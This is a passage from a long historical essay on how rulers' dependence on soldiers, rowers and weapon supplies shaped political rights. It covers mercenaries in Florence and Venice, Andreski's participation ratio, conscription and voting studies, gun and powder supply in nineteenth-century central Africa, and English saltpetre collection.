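where *g* is the share of citizens who support him, *w* is the wealth he enjoys as ruler, and *v* is the fraction of it that an all-mercenary army would cost him. The first bracket is his chance of staying in power, because the citizens in his army who oppose him will try to remove him. The rest is the wealth he keeps if they fail. His best choice, when it lies between 0 and 1, is

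c* = [2v − 1 + g(1 − v)] ÷ [2v(1 − g)]

Suppose mercenaries would cost a ruler 40 per cent of his wealth (v = 0.4). If half the citizens support him, he should fill a quarter of his army with citizens. He should use only mercenaries if a third or fewer support him, and only citizens if about 71 per cent or more do.

Florence and Venice broadly match this prediction. Florence went through repeated coups and relied increasingly on foreigners. Its roll of fully equipped citizen cavalry fell from 800 in 1260 to 300 in 1325, and mercenaries made up 98 per cent of the 2,040 horsemen it sent against Pisa in 1341. The government banned Florentines from owning swords in 1280. Venice, which was much more stable, raised an army of 3,300 entirely from its citizens in the 1320s.

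Leeson and Piano reject the idea that Florence hired mercenaries because warfare had become too difficult for amateurs. Many of the hired soldiers were not specialists, and citizens could have learned the necessary skills in two decades, while the age of mercenaries lasted two centuries. Two campaigns also suggest that politics decided whom Florence hired. In 1260 a government that distrusted the nobles, who traditionally fought on horseback, hired only cavalry. In 1302 a government with more reason to distrust the artisans and merchants, who fought on foot, hired only infantry.

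Leeson and Piano even assume in their model that citizens and mercenaries have equal fighting skill. This helps isolate the effect of loyalty, but they themselves describe the citizen militias as part-time amateurs. They also acknowledge that their evidence is limited to two cities and is not statistical. Caferro (2017), in *The Florentine Army in the Age of the Companies of Adventure*, counts the recruitment of fourteenth-century Italian armies among the most misunderstood subjects in medieval warfare, so the account of mercenaries displacing citizens may be too simple.

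Hiring mercenaries concentrated military experience in a small group, even if rulers chose them for their lack of local ties. Citizens who no longer served lost the chance to practise together, and in Florence many lost their weapons as well. Mercenary companies could extort money from their employers by threatening to loot or desert. From the late fourteenth century, Venice began to need more soldiers than it could find at home. It trained local men in Swiss pike and German handgun methods, and offered its mercenaries longer contracts, pensions, land and sometimes citizenship. The government made these concessions because it needed the mercenaries' service, but most recipients were professional soldiers from elsewhere.

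## Manpower: how many fighters a ruler needs

Venice offered its hired soldiers pensions and land because it needed more men than it could find at home. Stanislav Andreski based his theory of military participation on this kind of need. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), he argued that ordinary people tend to do better in societies that use a large share of them in war than in those where a few specialists do the fighting.

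### Andreski's ratio

Andreski's military participation ratio measures that share:

military participation ratio = people used for military purposes ÷ total population

A kingdom of 100,000 people that fights with 2,000 knights and retainers has a ratio of fighters to population of 2 per cent, while a city of the same size that calls up 15,000 citizens has a ratio of 15 per cent. Our World in Data's *Military personnel as a share of total population* (2026) gives a modern version of this ratio for 1816 to 2022. Such figures measure how many people a state keeps in uniform, which can differ from how many it needs. A government may keep conscripts in barracks out of habit, or lose a war because it called up too few.

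Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert (2011), in *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies*, cite Andreski but divide the number of warriors by the number of peasants, not by the total population. This makes little difference for small armies, since 2,000 warriors among 100,000 people are 2 per cent of the population and equal to 2.04 per cent of the peasants. A more important difference is that the model's warriors are a hereditary class that owns the land, and the ratio rises when this class takes a larger share of the harvest. Peasants gain nothing from such an increase, whereas Andreski's argument depends on the extra fighters being ordinary people.

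Andreski discussed the cost of equipment separately from the ratio. The two are related, but an expensive weapon can still need a large crew. Rowthorn and colleagues report that in Andreski's historical survey, more expensive weapons and training tended to go with a lower ratio and a greater economic advantage for warriors. Their model suggests how this could happen. A warrior's child costs more to raise than a peasant's because the child needs arms and training. When the extra cost rises, warrior families have fewer children, and the class shrinks until its members are rich enough to replace themselves.

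He also distinguished the ratio from the "facility of suppression", or how easily rulers can crush a revolt. A dictator may conscript millions of men to fight abroad and still have enough loyal police and machine guns to deal with any crowd at home. A medieval king might use very few of his subjects in war and yet be unable to punish villagers in a mountain valley who stopped paying taxes. The ratio mostly affects leverage through refusal, while the facility of suppression affects leverage through revolt.

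Andreski did not think a high ratio guaranteed equality. According to Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a blog post about the book, he expected armies to go on mobilising large parts of the population but also expected inequality to grow. One reason was that the "increasing preponderance of organized armed forces over the unarmed population", together with better transport, would make it fairly easy to keep people down.

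### The bargaining argument

The idea that military service brings political rights is older than Andreski. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, quote Max Weber's claim that the basis of democratisation "is everywhere purely military in character". As an argument about bargaining, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The ruler needs many fighters.
2. They must fight willingly, because reluctant soldiers desert, hide or surrender.
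3. They can refuse together.
4. Therefore the ruler has to pay them, and he pays in rights.

Any of the premises can be false while the others are true. A ruler with a few bombers may depend on very willing crews, but the crews are too few for their demands to help most people. Rulers can force people to do some kinds of military work. Soldiers who all hate the war may still obey if each expects the others to obey, or if the ruler can quickly train replacements.

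Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because rulers can reward soldiers in other ways. In *Rewarding Sacrifice*, Levy (2012) distinguishes material rewards, such as wages, pensions and job training, from the honour soldiers gain by serving. Honour is worth more when soldiers can turn it into something valuable in civilian life, above all rights. Levy calls this "convertibility" and thinks a high participation ratio increases it, because people regard a sacrifice as more legitimate when the burden looks evenly shared. He adds that in many autocracies soldiers receive direct advantages and no wider social contract develops.

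Soldiers may also gain status at other people's expense. Levy gives the example of Israel, where the exclusion of Palestinian citizens from military service raised the standing of the Mizrahim, Jewish immigrants from Muslim countries, who did serve. This is a problem for any theory that treats "the people" as a single bargainer. A ruler who needs half the population has a reason to reward that half, perhaps by giving them privileges over the rest. Levy offers these ideas as hypotheses for others to test.

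### Why a ruler might pay in votes

The northern rebels of 1536 went home because Henry VIII made them promises, which he then broke. Soldiers who fight for a promised pension run a similar risk, since the ruler may no longer need them when it falls due. Ticchi and Vindigni use this problem to explain why a ruling elite might give its soldiers the vote, even though paying them would cost it less.

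Their model has a rich elite, which rules at first, and a poorer majority, which does the fighting. The country is always in one of three conditions: war, the unstable peace that follows a war, or a stable peace in which another war is less likely. It wins a war only if enough citizens fight hard. Fighting hard is unpleasant and dangerous, and the state catches only some of those who shirk. A shirker whom it catches loses all future benefits from the government. A citizen will therefore fight hard if

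d × B ≥ k

where *d* is the chance that the state catches a shirker, *B* is the present value of what he would then lose, and *k* is the cost to him of fighting hard. If the state catches one shirker in four, and a man would pay $1,000 to avoid the fighting, his future benefits must be worth at least $4,000 to him.

The elite can offer the citizens nothing and lose the war, after which the enemy takes part of everyone's income for good. It can promise them benefits and stay in power. Or it can promise them the vote, knowing that a poor majority will tax it as heavily as possible. Benefits cost the elite less, but the citizens know that the elite will be tempted to stop paying once peace looks secure. The elite has to keep a promise of the vote only once, just after the war, when it still fears another war. If it breaks the promise, the citizens do not fight next time.

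Suppose, using invented numbers, that democracy would cost the elite 24 per cent of its income every year, and that benefits large enough to make the soldiers fight would cost it 20 per cent. The chance that a war begins next year is one in two just after a war and one in twenty in stable peace. The elite values next year's income 5 per cent less than this year's. It will then keep a promise of the vote only if defeat would cost it at least 36 per cent of its income, and it will keep paying benefits through a stable peace only if defeat would cost it at least 43 per cent.

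Below 36 per cent, the citizens get nothing. Between 36 and 43 per cent, they get the vote, because it is the only promise they can believe. Above 43 per cent, the elite is frightened enough to keep paying benefits, so it can secure their effort without giving up power. Ticchi and Vindigni therefore conclude that democracy is most likely when the foreign threat is intermediate. They use the model to explain why Prussia, and later Germany, developed a welfare state without becoming democratic, while Britain and the United States extended the vote.

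The model shows that the bargaining argument can work without any threat of revolt, since the citizens' only leverage is that they may not fight the next war. But it assumes that the elite can never take power back after conceding it, even by a coup, and that the citizens have no trouble acting together. Ticchi and Vindigni set aside an outcome, allowed by their equations, in which nobody fights because everyone expects the others to shirk. They also limit their claim to mass armies, so it doesn't cover countries that fight with professionals.

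### Triremes and galleys

Oared warships are a good test because they were expensive and needed many men. An Athenian trireme had a crew of 200, about 170 of them rowers. At a drachma a day each, which was good pay, the crew cost 6,000 drachmas a month, about as much as the hull. Judged by cost, the trireme would belong with the battleship among Orwell's tyrannical weapons, yet Athens became both the strongest naval power in Greece and its best-known democracy.

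Ancient writers who disliked democracy linked it to the need for fighters. The "Old Oligarch" is the modern name for the unknown author of a pamphlet on the Athenian constitution, probably from the 420s BC. He thought it fair that the poor of Athens had more than the rich, because the poor rowed the ships and gave the city its power. About a century later, Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that the men who served in the fleet had strengthened the democracy by winning the battle of Salamis against the Persians in 480 BC. He also argued more generally that cavalry favours oligarchy, since only the rich can keep horses, while light infantry and navies favour democracy. Ticchi and Vindigni likewise cite Athens as an early case in which the need for soldiers and sailors led to wider citizenship.

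The rowers used their leverage in 411 BC, after oligarchs known as the Four Hundred seized power in Athens while much of the fleet was at the island of Samos. The crews and soldiers there rejected the new government and elected their own commanders. Athens depended on imported grain, and without a fleet the oligarchs could not protect the ships that brought it. The oligarchs fell after about four months, and full democracy returned the following year. Some of the men at Samos had also wanted to sail home and attack the oligarchs, so the case combines refusal with a threat of revolt.

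The fleet cannot fully explain Athenian democracy. Cleisthenes reformed the constitution in 508 BC, some 25 years before Athens built its large fleet. Corinth also had many triremes but remained an oligarchy. Athens restored its democracy in 403 BC, after losing the war with Sparta and nearly all its ships. The rowers probably strengthened a democracy that already existed, and they helped save it at least once.

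Foreigners and slaves rowed alongside citizens in the Athenian fleet, and they normally got no vote for it. In 406 BC, when Athens was desperately short of men, it offered slaves their freedom if they would row, and after the victory at Arginusae it freed them and gave them citizen rights. This fits the bargaining argument very well, but Athens made the offer only in an emergency. Aristotle thought a well-run city should avoid having to give rowers citizen rights. He recommended manning the ships with farm labourers and other non-citizen dependants, commanded by citizen marines.

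Rulers in the early modern Mediterranean also used convicts and slaves to row their war galleys. A sixteenth-century war galley often had about 150 rowers, and a large French galley of the late seventeenth century had around 260. Venice had mostly used free oarsmen but began sending out galleys rowed by convicts in the 1540s. Spain and France used both convicts and Muslim slaves, and the Ottomans used Christian captives alongside free and conscripted rowers. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, his courts sent many Protestants to the galleys.

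An ordinary war galley needed nearly as many rowers as a trireme, and the large French galleys needed more, but most of the convicts and slaves who rowed them won no rights. Unlike the Athenian citizens who rowed triremes, they could not refuse. Guards chained them to the benches and could see when anyone stopped pulling, so in Ticchi and Vindigni's terms the chance of catching a shirker was close to one. The ruler could have them whipped, so he did not need to offer them future benefits.

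A change in rowing technique made forced labour easier to use. On a trireme, every man had his own oar and had to keep time with 169 others. During the sixteenth century, galleys moved from one man per oar to larger oars, each pulled by several men, only one of whom needed much skill. Before this change, free rowers had been valuable partly because they were hard to replace.

Even commanders who used chained rowers sometimes needed men who would fight willingly. Before the battle of Lepanto in 1571, Don John of Austria, who led the Christian fleet, is said to have unchained his Christian convicts, armed them and promised to free those who fought well. He needed men as badly as Athens had in 406 BC, and he made a similar offer of personal freedom. But a pardon gave these men no share in governing Spain or Venice.

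### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) argue that the larger change towards mass armies came after the French Revolution and depended on railways. Historians often date the mass army to the Revolution itself, when the government declared in 1793 that the whole nation was liable for service. The ​paper uses figures on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, covering each army's size, its share of the population and how the state recruited it.

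They first looked for changes at three dates: 1789, the year of the French Revolution; 1859, when France made the first major use of railways in a war; and 1970, an important year in the development of cruise missiles. Both army size and the share of the population in the army rose after 1859 and fell after 1970. Across the thirteen countries, neither measure showed a statistically significant rise after 1789.

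Common estimates for France show the same pattern. Louis XIV had about 340,000 soldiers in the 1690s, a little under 2 per cent of the population. The revolutionary army reached roughly 750,000 in 1794, still less than 3 per cent. In August 1914 France mobilised about 3.8 million men, or nearly 10 per cent. The Revolution produced a larger army, but the increase between 1794 and 1914 was far greater.

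Before railways, food was the main limit on the size of armies. Somebody had to carry any supplies an army brought, so armies usually took food from the land around them, and a very large army would soon eat everything nearby. Onorato and colleagues suggest that Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Trains could bring food and ammunition to millions of men, and the telegraph allowed generals to command them. To find so many soldiers, states had to recruit from most of society.

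Precision weapons had the opposite effect, because satellites, lasers and computers allowed a small force to hit distant targets that would once have required a large army. Mass armies became less useful to great powers, although the war in Ukraine has shown that they still have uses. AI might one day reduce the need for manpower in a similar way, by doing some of the work of soldiers and officials.

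Changes at particular dates could have many causes, so Onorato and colleagues also compared countries by their kilometres of railway and whether they had cruise missiles. Countries with more railway mobilised a larger share of their people, and countries with cruise missiles a smaller share. Once they included these two measures, the dates 1859 and 1970 no longer made a statistically significant difference. They controlled for population, income, political regime and nationalism, using literacy as a rough measure of nationalism.

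The railway result could be misleading if states built more railways because they wanted large armies. The researchers cite evidence that governments expecting war took over railways and influenced their routes but, with a few exceptions, did not build more of them. They have no similar evidence for cruise missiles, and the later decline has at least one other plausible explanation. As people get richer, soldiers become more expensive compared with equipment, so governments have a reason to buy more equipment and employ fewer soldiers.

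Nationalism may still have mattered in combination with railways. Onorato and colleagues found no independent effect of literacy on mobilisation, but railways had a larger effect where literacy was higher. One interpretation is that national feeling made people willing to serve, and railways made it possible to feed them. In the bargaining argument these are separate requirements, since a ruler may need millions of men but be unable to count on their willingness to serve.

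These findings weaken the claim that the need for mass armies brought about the American and French revolutions. Eighteenth-century rulers needed many musketeers, but not an unusually large share of their subjects compared with the previous century. The argument better fits the period from the 1860s to the world wars, when armies were at their largest and many states extended the vote. The findings also mean that a ruler's need for soldiers can depend on something other than the soldiers' own weapons, such as whether railways can supply them, which made little difference to the cost of a rifle.

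### Conscription and the vote

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested whether states that conscripted their citizens were more likely to give them the vote. They started with 9,480 country-years (each is one country in one year) and left out those in which all adult men could already vote, leaving 1,371. In those years, states extended the vote to men of additional social classes 47 times, first in Portugal in 1834 and last in Brazil in 1985.

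Conscription alone made no clear difference. The combination of conscription and war did, even after the researchers allowed for income, economic growth, urbanisation, inequality in landholding, and dependence on oil and minerals. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people in battle within twelve months. Their model gives these chances that a country will extend the male vote in a given year:

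| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Only the 11.9 per cent figure differs from the others by a statistically significant amount. The gap between 1.5 and 2.3 per cent is not significant. If these yearly chances held throughout a four-year war, a country with conscription would have about a 40 per cent chance of extending the vote during the war, compared with about 6 per cent for a country without conscription.

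Britain and Canada illustrate the pattern. Britain introduced conscription in 1916. In 1918 it abolished the property requirement for male voters and gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property test. Canada's Military Voters Act of 1917 gave the vote to everyone serving in the country's forces, including female nurses and Indigenous soldiers, when many Canadians opposed conscription.

Ingesson and colleagues also count Germany as a country that extended the vote, since all men over 25 could vote for the new national parliament in 1871, just after the war with France. This example is weaker than it looks, because the North German Confederation had held elections on the same basis since 1867, before the war. German voters also could not remove the chancellor, who answered to the emperor, so Ticchi and Vindigni can treat Germany as a country that did not democratise despite its broad franchise.

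A conscript who gains the vote may still live under a government that he cannot dismiss. The researchers also looked at transitions to democracy, which they defined as free elections, a government responsible to voters or a legislature, and the vote for most men. Among 6,317 country-years under authoritarian rule, they found no link between conscription and such a transition, either in general or just after a war. Only three transitions came in the same year as an extension of the vote.

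Ingesson and colleagues considered two reasons why conscription might bring political change. Governments may give soldiers the vote in exchange for service, or they may fear that armed and trained men will revolt. The researchers favour exchange, largely because they found that conscription was followed by extensions of the male vote, mainly during wars. A government that feared revolution should have made broader reforms, such as holding competitive elections or giving up royal control of ministers. It should also have been most frightened just after a war, when the soldiers were no longer fighting a foreign enemy but had not yet gone home.

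They also tested whether conscription made states more likely to extend the vote to women in reforms that affected only women. States rarely conscripted women, so if they gave the vote in return for military service, conscription should have had no such effect. They found no effect in wartime. In peacetime the link was, if anything, negative until they allowed for the other factors. This makes it less likely that the result for men reflects only a general tendency to widen the vote during wars.

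Exchange probably explains these results better than fear does, but fear is hard to rule out. Soldiers sometimes revolt before a war is over, as the Petrograd garrison did in Russia in 1917. A government that has seen this happen elsewhere may extend the vote during the war because it fears its own troops. Adam Przeworski, whose data on voting rights the researchers used, had concluded that the threat of revolution was the main cause of such reforms. The two motives can also be hard to tell apart, because a government that gives people the vote under threat has good reason to call it a reward for patriotism.

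Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that countries with conscription had fewer coups, although conscripts might be expected to protect elected governments by refusing together to obey their officers. Argentina had conscription during the coups of 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973. In the early 1960s, French conscripts helped defeat a revolt by officers against President de Gaulle by refusing to obey the rebels, but the researchers think this was an exception. Military organisations train people to obey, and soldiers who want to refuse have trouble coordinating. Professional officers also have most of the expertise in a conscript army.

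These observational data cannot prove that conscription caused the extensions. The researchers used information from the previous year to reduce the risk of confusing cause and effect, and the result held when they allowed for fixed differences between countries. But governments are more likely to conscript in large and dangerous wars, which also give more leverage to munitions workers, trade unions and opposition parties. With only 47 extensions, a few unusual wars could strongly affect the estimate.

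The data also record conscription only as present or absent. A state that drafts one person in a hundred looks the same as one that drafts one in ten, so the results cannot test Andreski's view that people gain more rights when a ruler needs more of them.

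## Supply: what can be withheld after a weapon is in hand

Conscripts can't fight for long if nobody sends them ammunition. Supply control covers production, ammunition, parts and repair, and replacement by newer models.

### Four things a supplier can withhold

In the nineteenth century, traders carried large numbers of flintlock muskets from the Angolan coast into central Africa. European makers produced the muskets for this market and could have stopped. That would have kept guns from people who had none, but it would not have affected the guns already sold.

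A flintlock needs a flint to make the spark, shot, and gunpowder. Macola (2010), in *Reassessing the Significance of Firearms in Central Africa*, describes how people in what is now north-western Zambia made their own flints and loaded their muskets with most kinds of home-made shot. Gunpowder came with traders, so it was the only one of the three that an outsider could easily withhold.

Owners could usually get repairs locally too. Musket makers typically used wrought iron, which is softer than steel, and African smiths already knew how to work iron. In 1875 the Czech explorer Emil Holub watched an official of the Lozi kingdom, on the upper Zambezi, mend a gun with hammers, chisels, pincers and bellows that the man had made himself.

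Replacement matters because a working musket may be of little use once the enemy has something better. Storey's *Guns, Race, and Power in Colonial South Africa* reports that European armies flooded world markets with cheap second-hand muzzle-loaders as they changed to faster and more accurate guns. Old weapons can therefore become cheaper just as they become less useful against a government. A government can also permit the old model and withhold the new one. *Guns in African History* (Stapleton, 2018) reviews a study of colonial Nigeria, where the British let ordinary people own muzzle-loaders but at first reserved revolvers and breech-loading rifles for Europeans. The muzzle-loaders also used huge quantities of imported powder, which the British supplied during the Second World War in exchange for rubber and palm oil.

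### How long a stock lasts

A *stock* is what a user already holds, and a *flow* is what must keep arriving for use to continue. Suppose a force holds S rounds of ammunition, fires u rounds a day and receives r rounds a day. If r is less than u, its store shrinks by u − r every day, so it can fight for

S ÷ (u − r) days

A hypothetical force holds 600,000 rounds, fires 20,000 a day and receives 5,000 a day. It can fight for 600,000 ÷ 15,000 = 40 days. If its supplier cuts it off, it can fight for 600,000 ÷ 20,000 = 30 days. If the supplier resumes deliveries and the force halves its firing, it can fight for 600,000 ÷ 5,000 = 120 days.

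In this example the cut-off makes the ammunition run out only ten days sooner, because the supplier was providing only a quarter of what the force fired. If he had been sending 15,000 rounds a day, the store would have lasted 120 days with his deliveries and 30 without them. The force can also respond by firing less. At 10,000 rounds a day, its store would last 60 days without deliveries, longer than the 40 days it would have lasted with them at the old rate. But the force might have to call off an attack to save that much ammunition, so a cut-off can change what a commander does long before his store is empty.

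The same supplier would have much less power over the rifles. Suppose the force has 10,000 of them and loses 100 a month to damage and capture. A year after the last delivery, it would still have 8,800. A cut-off works quickly only on goods that are used up, because durable goods stay useful until they wear out or become obsolete.

### Other suppliers, substitutes and smugglers

The faster a user runs down his stock, the less time he has to find another source. Whether he can find one in that time depends on how many suppliers there are, how long a substitute takes to build, and how easy the goods are to smuggle.

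When many suppliers compete, as in Orwell's example of the rifle, a refusal by one of them achieves little. A *chokepoint* is a stage of supply with few suppliers that users cannot quickly replace. It can be in transport as well as manufacturing. If a dozen gunmakers compete but all their goods have to cross one river by ferry, an enemy who holds the ferry can cut off the buyer.

A substitute for a lost supply must be ready before the stock runs out. A powder mill that takes a year to build can save an army only if its powder lasts that long. A ruler who expects a cut-off can therefore prepare by storing more, by learning to make the goods, or both. Storey mentions the West African ruler Samori Touré, who fought the French with modern rifles and supported local gunsmiths.

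Smuggling can defeat even a sole supplier if he can't control what happens to the goods after he sells them. Britain's North-Western Rhodesia, which included the Lozi kingdom, banned unlicensed imports of guns and powder in 1901, but Macola shows that the ban achieved little at first. Portuguese officials in neighbouring Angola had weak control over their own territory, and the British suspected them of profiting from the trade. Britain and Portugal also disputed the border until 1905, so traders could escape British patrols by retreating into the disputed land, which the patrols avoided for fear of a diplomatic incident. In 1903 a police officer confiscated about 50 guns and 100 bags of powder in one district, yet reported that every African man there had a gun and that many had two or three. When the government required permits in the 1920s, officials in another district registered 600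 guns in a year and thought there were over 3,000.

### Goody and the "means of destruction"

If outsiders supply the weapons, a ruler who controls his subjects' access to those suppliers can decide who gets armed. In *Technology, Tradition and the State in Africa* (1971), the anthropologist Jack Goody used this idea to explain why West African kingdoms differed from feudal Europe and from one another.

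Jack Goody's argument starts with land. In Western Europe land was scarce, and lords had power over people because they owned it. West Africa had plenty of land but too few people to work it, so owning land gave a ruler much less power. *Jack Goody's vision of world history and Africa today* (Hart, 2011) explains that rulers there controlled people through monopolies of the "means of destruction", such as horses and guns. Centralised states used them to raid their less centralised neighbours for slaves.

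Goody found that political structure varied with the type of weapon. In Storey's summary, forest states such as Asante, Benin and Dahomey tended to have slave armies with guns, under the close control of a central ruler. Savannah states such as Oyo and Gonja tended to fight with cavalry and were less centralised.

Both guns and horses were expensive, so price alone can't explain the difference between forest and savannah. The need for continuing supplies may help explain it. A nobleman can feed his horse from his own fields without the king's permission. A musketeer needs powder, and where powder arrives through a few trading towns, the king can take control of it. The horseman still depends on traders to replace a horse that dies, but he needs them less often than the musketeer does.

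By the same reasoning, bows should be very hard to monopolise, because villagers, like the English longbowmen, could soon replace any that a ruler confiscated. Iron arrowheads are a partial exception. *Warfare in Pre-Colonial Africa* (Chidume, Oko-Otu et al., 2021) describes ironworking as the exclusive knowledge of blacksmiths, who made weapons and went to war with the army to supply and repair them. A king who controlled the smiths would have had some influence even over archers, though he would have had to watch many small forges instead of a few trading towns.

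Storey describes a study by the historian Joseph Smaldone that supports Goody's argument. In the late nineteenth century, rulers in the Central Sudan, the savannah around Lake Chad, bought modern firearms and trained slave-soldiers to use them. This did not change warfare much, but it made vassals more dependent on their rulers. Storey objects that both Goody and Smaldone examine how guns affected states but say little about how states affected guns, for example by regulating them. A king's control of guns may be the source of his power or a result of it.

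### Who controlled the guns on the upper Zambezi

The Lozi kingdom at first appears to fit Goody's argument. King Sipopa, who ruled after the Lozi overthrew foreign conquerors in 1864, kept the gun trade for himself. He also claimed all ivory, the main export, and made it a capital offence for anyone else to trade in it. He lent guns to chiefs and hunters and could recall them whenever he liked. The official whom Holub saw mending a gun was the "governor of the arsenal", who supervised the ammunition and all the kingdom's smiths. Sipopa therefore had at least some control over most of what a gun owner needed. Holub estimated that traders had brought in about 2,270 firearms within a few years.

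Macola concludes that guns helped the Lozi kings to centralise power. But they did not save King Sipopa. Rebels overthrew him in 1876, and one of their first acts was to throw most of his guns into the Zambezi. Sipopa had the right to recall guns he had lent, but this depended on the borrowers' willingness to return them. Lewanika, who took the throne in 1878, started with comparatively few guns and then restored the royal monopoly. The monopoly may have strengthened the monarchy over time, but it did not guarantee any king's safety.

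The evidence about the kings' motives is also thin. Stapleton criticises Macola's later book, *The Gun in Central Africa*, for claiming with little support that Lozi kings used guns as symbols of modernity. He thinks the kings may have wanted guns to prevent another foreign conquest.

The Luvale, who lived north of the Lozi, are harder to reconcile with Goody's argument. They bought the same kind of musket from the same Angolan traders and also depended on imported powder, but no ruler monopolised the guns or the powder. In 1900 a British official reported that at one chief's settlement it was as rare to see a man without a gun as a woman without her baby. Imported guns can therefore spread widely among ordinary people.

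Macola attributes the difference to the political systems already in place. Lozi kings had long controlled their subjects' trade, while power among the Luvale was spread among several chiefs, and ordinary villagers dealt with the caravans themselves. The goods people sold may have mattered too, because a king can claim every elephant tusk more easily than he can claim all the beeswax, which the Luvale exported along with slaves and ivory. A ruler can control guns by controlling the goods that pay for them, even if he controls no gunmakers.

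Luvale men used their guns to hunt, to attack passing caravans, and to raid their Lunda neighbours for slaves. Their chiefs could not easily take the guns away, but the clearest losers were the Lunda. Luvale chiefs already had less power than Lozi kings before the guns arrived, so the guns do not explain that difference.

### Msiri's gunpowder

Msiri was a caravan leader who conquered much of Katanga, in the south of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in the 1850s and 1860s. In *Guerrilla Warfare in Katanga*, Macola and Hogan describe how he and his followers, the Yeke, lived by taking ivory and slaves from the people they conquered. Like Sipopa, he monopolised the exports that paid for guns. By 1884 he had 2,000 or 3,000 flintlocks, more than any other ruler in the region. He personally entrusted guns to about twenty men in each raiding party, and the other sixty to a hundred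 carried lighter weapons.

He had a large stock of muskets, but they depended on supplies of powder from the Angolan coast. The Yeke never learned to make their own powder, and the caravans that brought it had to cross the Lualaba River to reach them.

In February 1891 the Sanga, a people Msiri had conquered, rebelled. They had some muskets, and they burned houses in his capital, Bunkeya, at night. They also stopped and looted caravans at the Lualaba ferries and on the roads leading to them. The powder sellers were still willing to trade with Msiri, but the Sanga controlled a chokepoint between them. A shortage of powder forced him to delay his counter-attack for several months.

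In May an official of the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, gave Msiri some gunpowder, and a well-stocked caravan forced its way through the blockade. These supplies let him send out two expeditions. One drove the Sanga's senior chief from his town, but neither won a decisive victory. By October or November Msiri was short of powder again, and more than half the people of Bunkeya had fled.

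The blockade delayed Msiri, but he lost control for other reasons too. His forces failed to end the revolt even when they had powder. He was also fighting two neighbouring rulers, and the year was exceptionally dry. Sanga raiders made it dangerous to farm away from the capital, which worsened the famine. The rebels had wide popular support because many people hated the Yeke.

Even so, the Sanga revolt is a rare case in which conquered people used supply control against the ruler who had conquered them. Msiri depended on imports, which the Sanga could block without defeating his army. The blockade also helped supply the Sanga themselves. In late 1891 the Sanga leader Mulowanyama let a missionary travel on to Bunkeya only if the porters carrying powder stayed behind until they had traded all of it locally.

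The rebellion reduced Msiri's ivory tribute that year to almost nothing, but the rebels did not keep their independence for long. In December 1891 an expedition for the Congo Free State reached Bunkeya with 300 men, 200 of them carrying modern breech-loaders. Its leader refused to give Msiri powder, and one of its officers shot Msiri dead. The Yeke moved next to a Free State post and fought for their new protectors, who supplied them with guns and ammunition. A Belgian commander's men mutilated the enemy dead partly because he wanted to monitor how they used their cartridges.

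The Yeke now depended on a colonial army instead of Angolan caravans, and they benefited from the change. With Belgian help, they again raided the people who had rebelled. In March 1899 the allies bombarded Mulowanyama's village, and when the defenders withdrew into tunnels, the attackers sealed the entrances with boulders. After more than three months the food ran out, and thirteen survivors surrendered. A Belgian officer found 178 bodies and 142 guns inside.

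Stapleton reports that by the 1930s, when imported guns had become hard to get, local craftsmen were making old-style muskets from scrap and industrial products. They also made gunpowder from charcoal and saltpetre, but still had to import the saltpetre.

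## State control of saltpetre, gunpowder and gunmaking

The African craftsmen who could make everything in their gunpowder except the saltpetre had the same problem as many European kings before them. Gunpowder was usually six parts saltpetre by weight to one part each of charcoal and sulphur. The charcoal and sulphur are the fuel, and saltpetre, or potassium nitrate, supplies the oxygen that lets them burn fast enough inside a closed barrel to drive out a bullet. Orwell was right that gunsmiths almost anywhere could make a musket, but its owner could not fire it without saltpetre for the powder.

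### Where saltpetre came from

Nitrates form naturally in earth soaked with dung and urine. *Calcium gunpowder* (2015) explains that rotting waste gives off ammonia, which one kind of bacterium turns into nitrite, and another kind then turns the nitrite into nitrate. Both kinds need neutral or slightly alkaline surroundings, but rotting matter is acidic, so saltpetre makers added lime.

They could also speed up the process by building a special heap, called a nitre-bed. The Power of Petitioning's *1668, William Baber, a gunpowder maker, requests payment for providing powder* describes how workers mixed manure with earth or straw, covered it against the rain, kept it moist with urine and turned it often. After about a year they washed water through the heap. This gave them mostly calcium nitrate, which makes poor gunpowder because it absorbs damp from the air. They then filtered the liquid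 through potash, which replaced the calcium with potassium:

Ca(NO₃)₂ + K₂CO₃ → 2KNO₃ + CaCO₃

The calcium carbonate settled out as a solid, and boiling down the remaining liquid produced crystals of saltpetre.

Every farm had the raw materials for saltpetre, so no ruler could restrict access to them. But a nitre-bed took about a year to produce anything, and an army could use up the bed's output in an afternoon. It was quicker to dig up earth that had been soaking for decades under stables, dovecotes and houses, so a government that needed saltpetre urgently had to send people into its subjects' buildings.

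### The English saltpetremen

Cressy's *Saltpeter* (2013) describes how agents of the English Crown dug for saltpetre in homes, barns and even churches. The Crown began looking for a domestic supply in 1515, when Henry VIII commissioned a German, Hans Wolf, to gather saltpetre wherever he could find it in England. According to a review of the book in *Reviews in History*, England still imported as much as 90 per cent of its saltpetre when Elizabeth I became queen in 1558.

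Elizabeth's councillors worried that Europe's religious conflicts would interrupt this supply. They looked for new sellers in North Africa and Russia, and considered large central works like those on the continent. In the end they gave commissions to "saltpetremen", who could dig wherever they found suitable earth, and set aside property owners' complaints. By the end of Elizabeth's reign in 1603, the saltpetremen were supplying up to half of the saltpetre the kingdom needed each year.

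The Crown seems to have controlled gunpowder for security and money rather than to keep it from the people. Cressy emphasises national security, while Morris (2000), in *The Role of the Government in the Import Substitution of Sailcloth, Cordage*, a thesis that also covers gunpowder, argues that the Crown's main concern was money. Officials bought military goods wherever they were cheap, or from sources that brought them a profit, and often gave home industries little support. Neither defence against foreign enemies nor revenue required the Crown to disarm its subjects, but its control of gunpowder still allowed it to withhold supplies from them.

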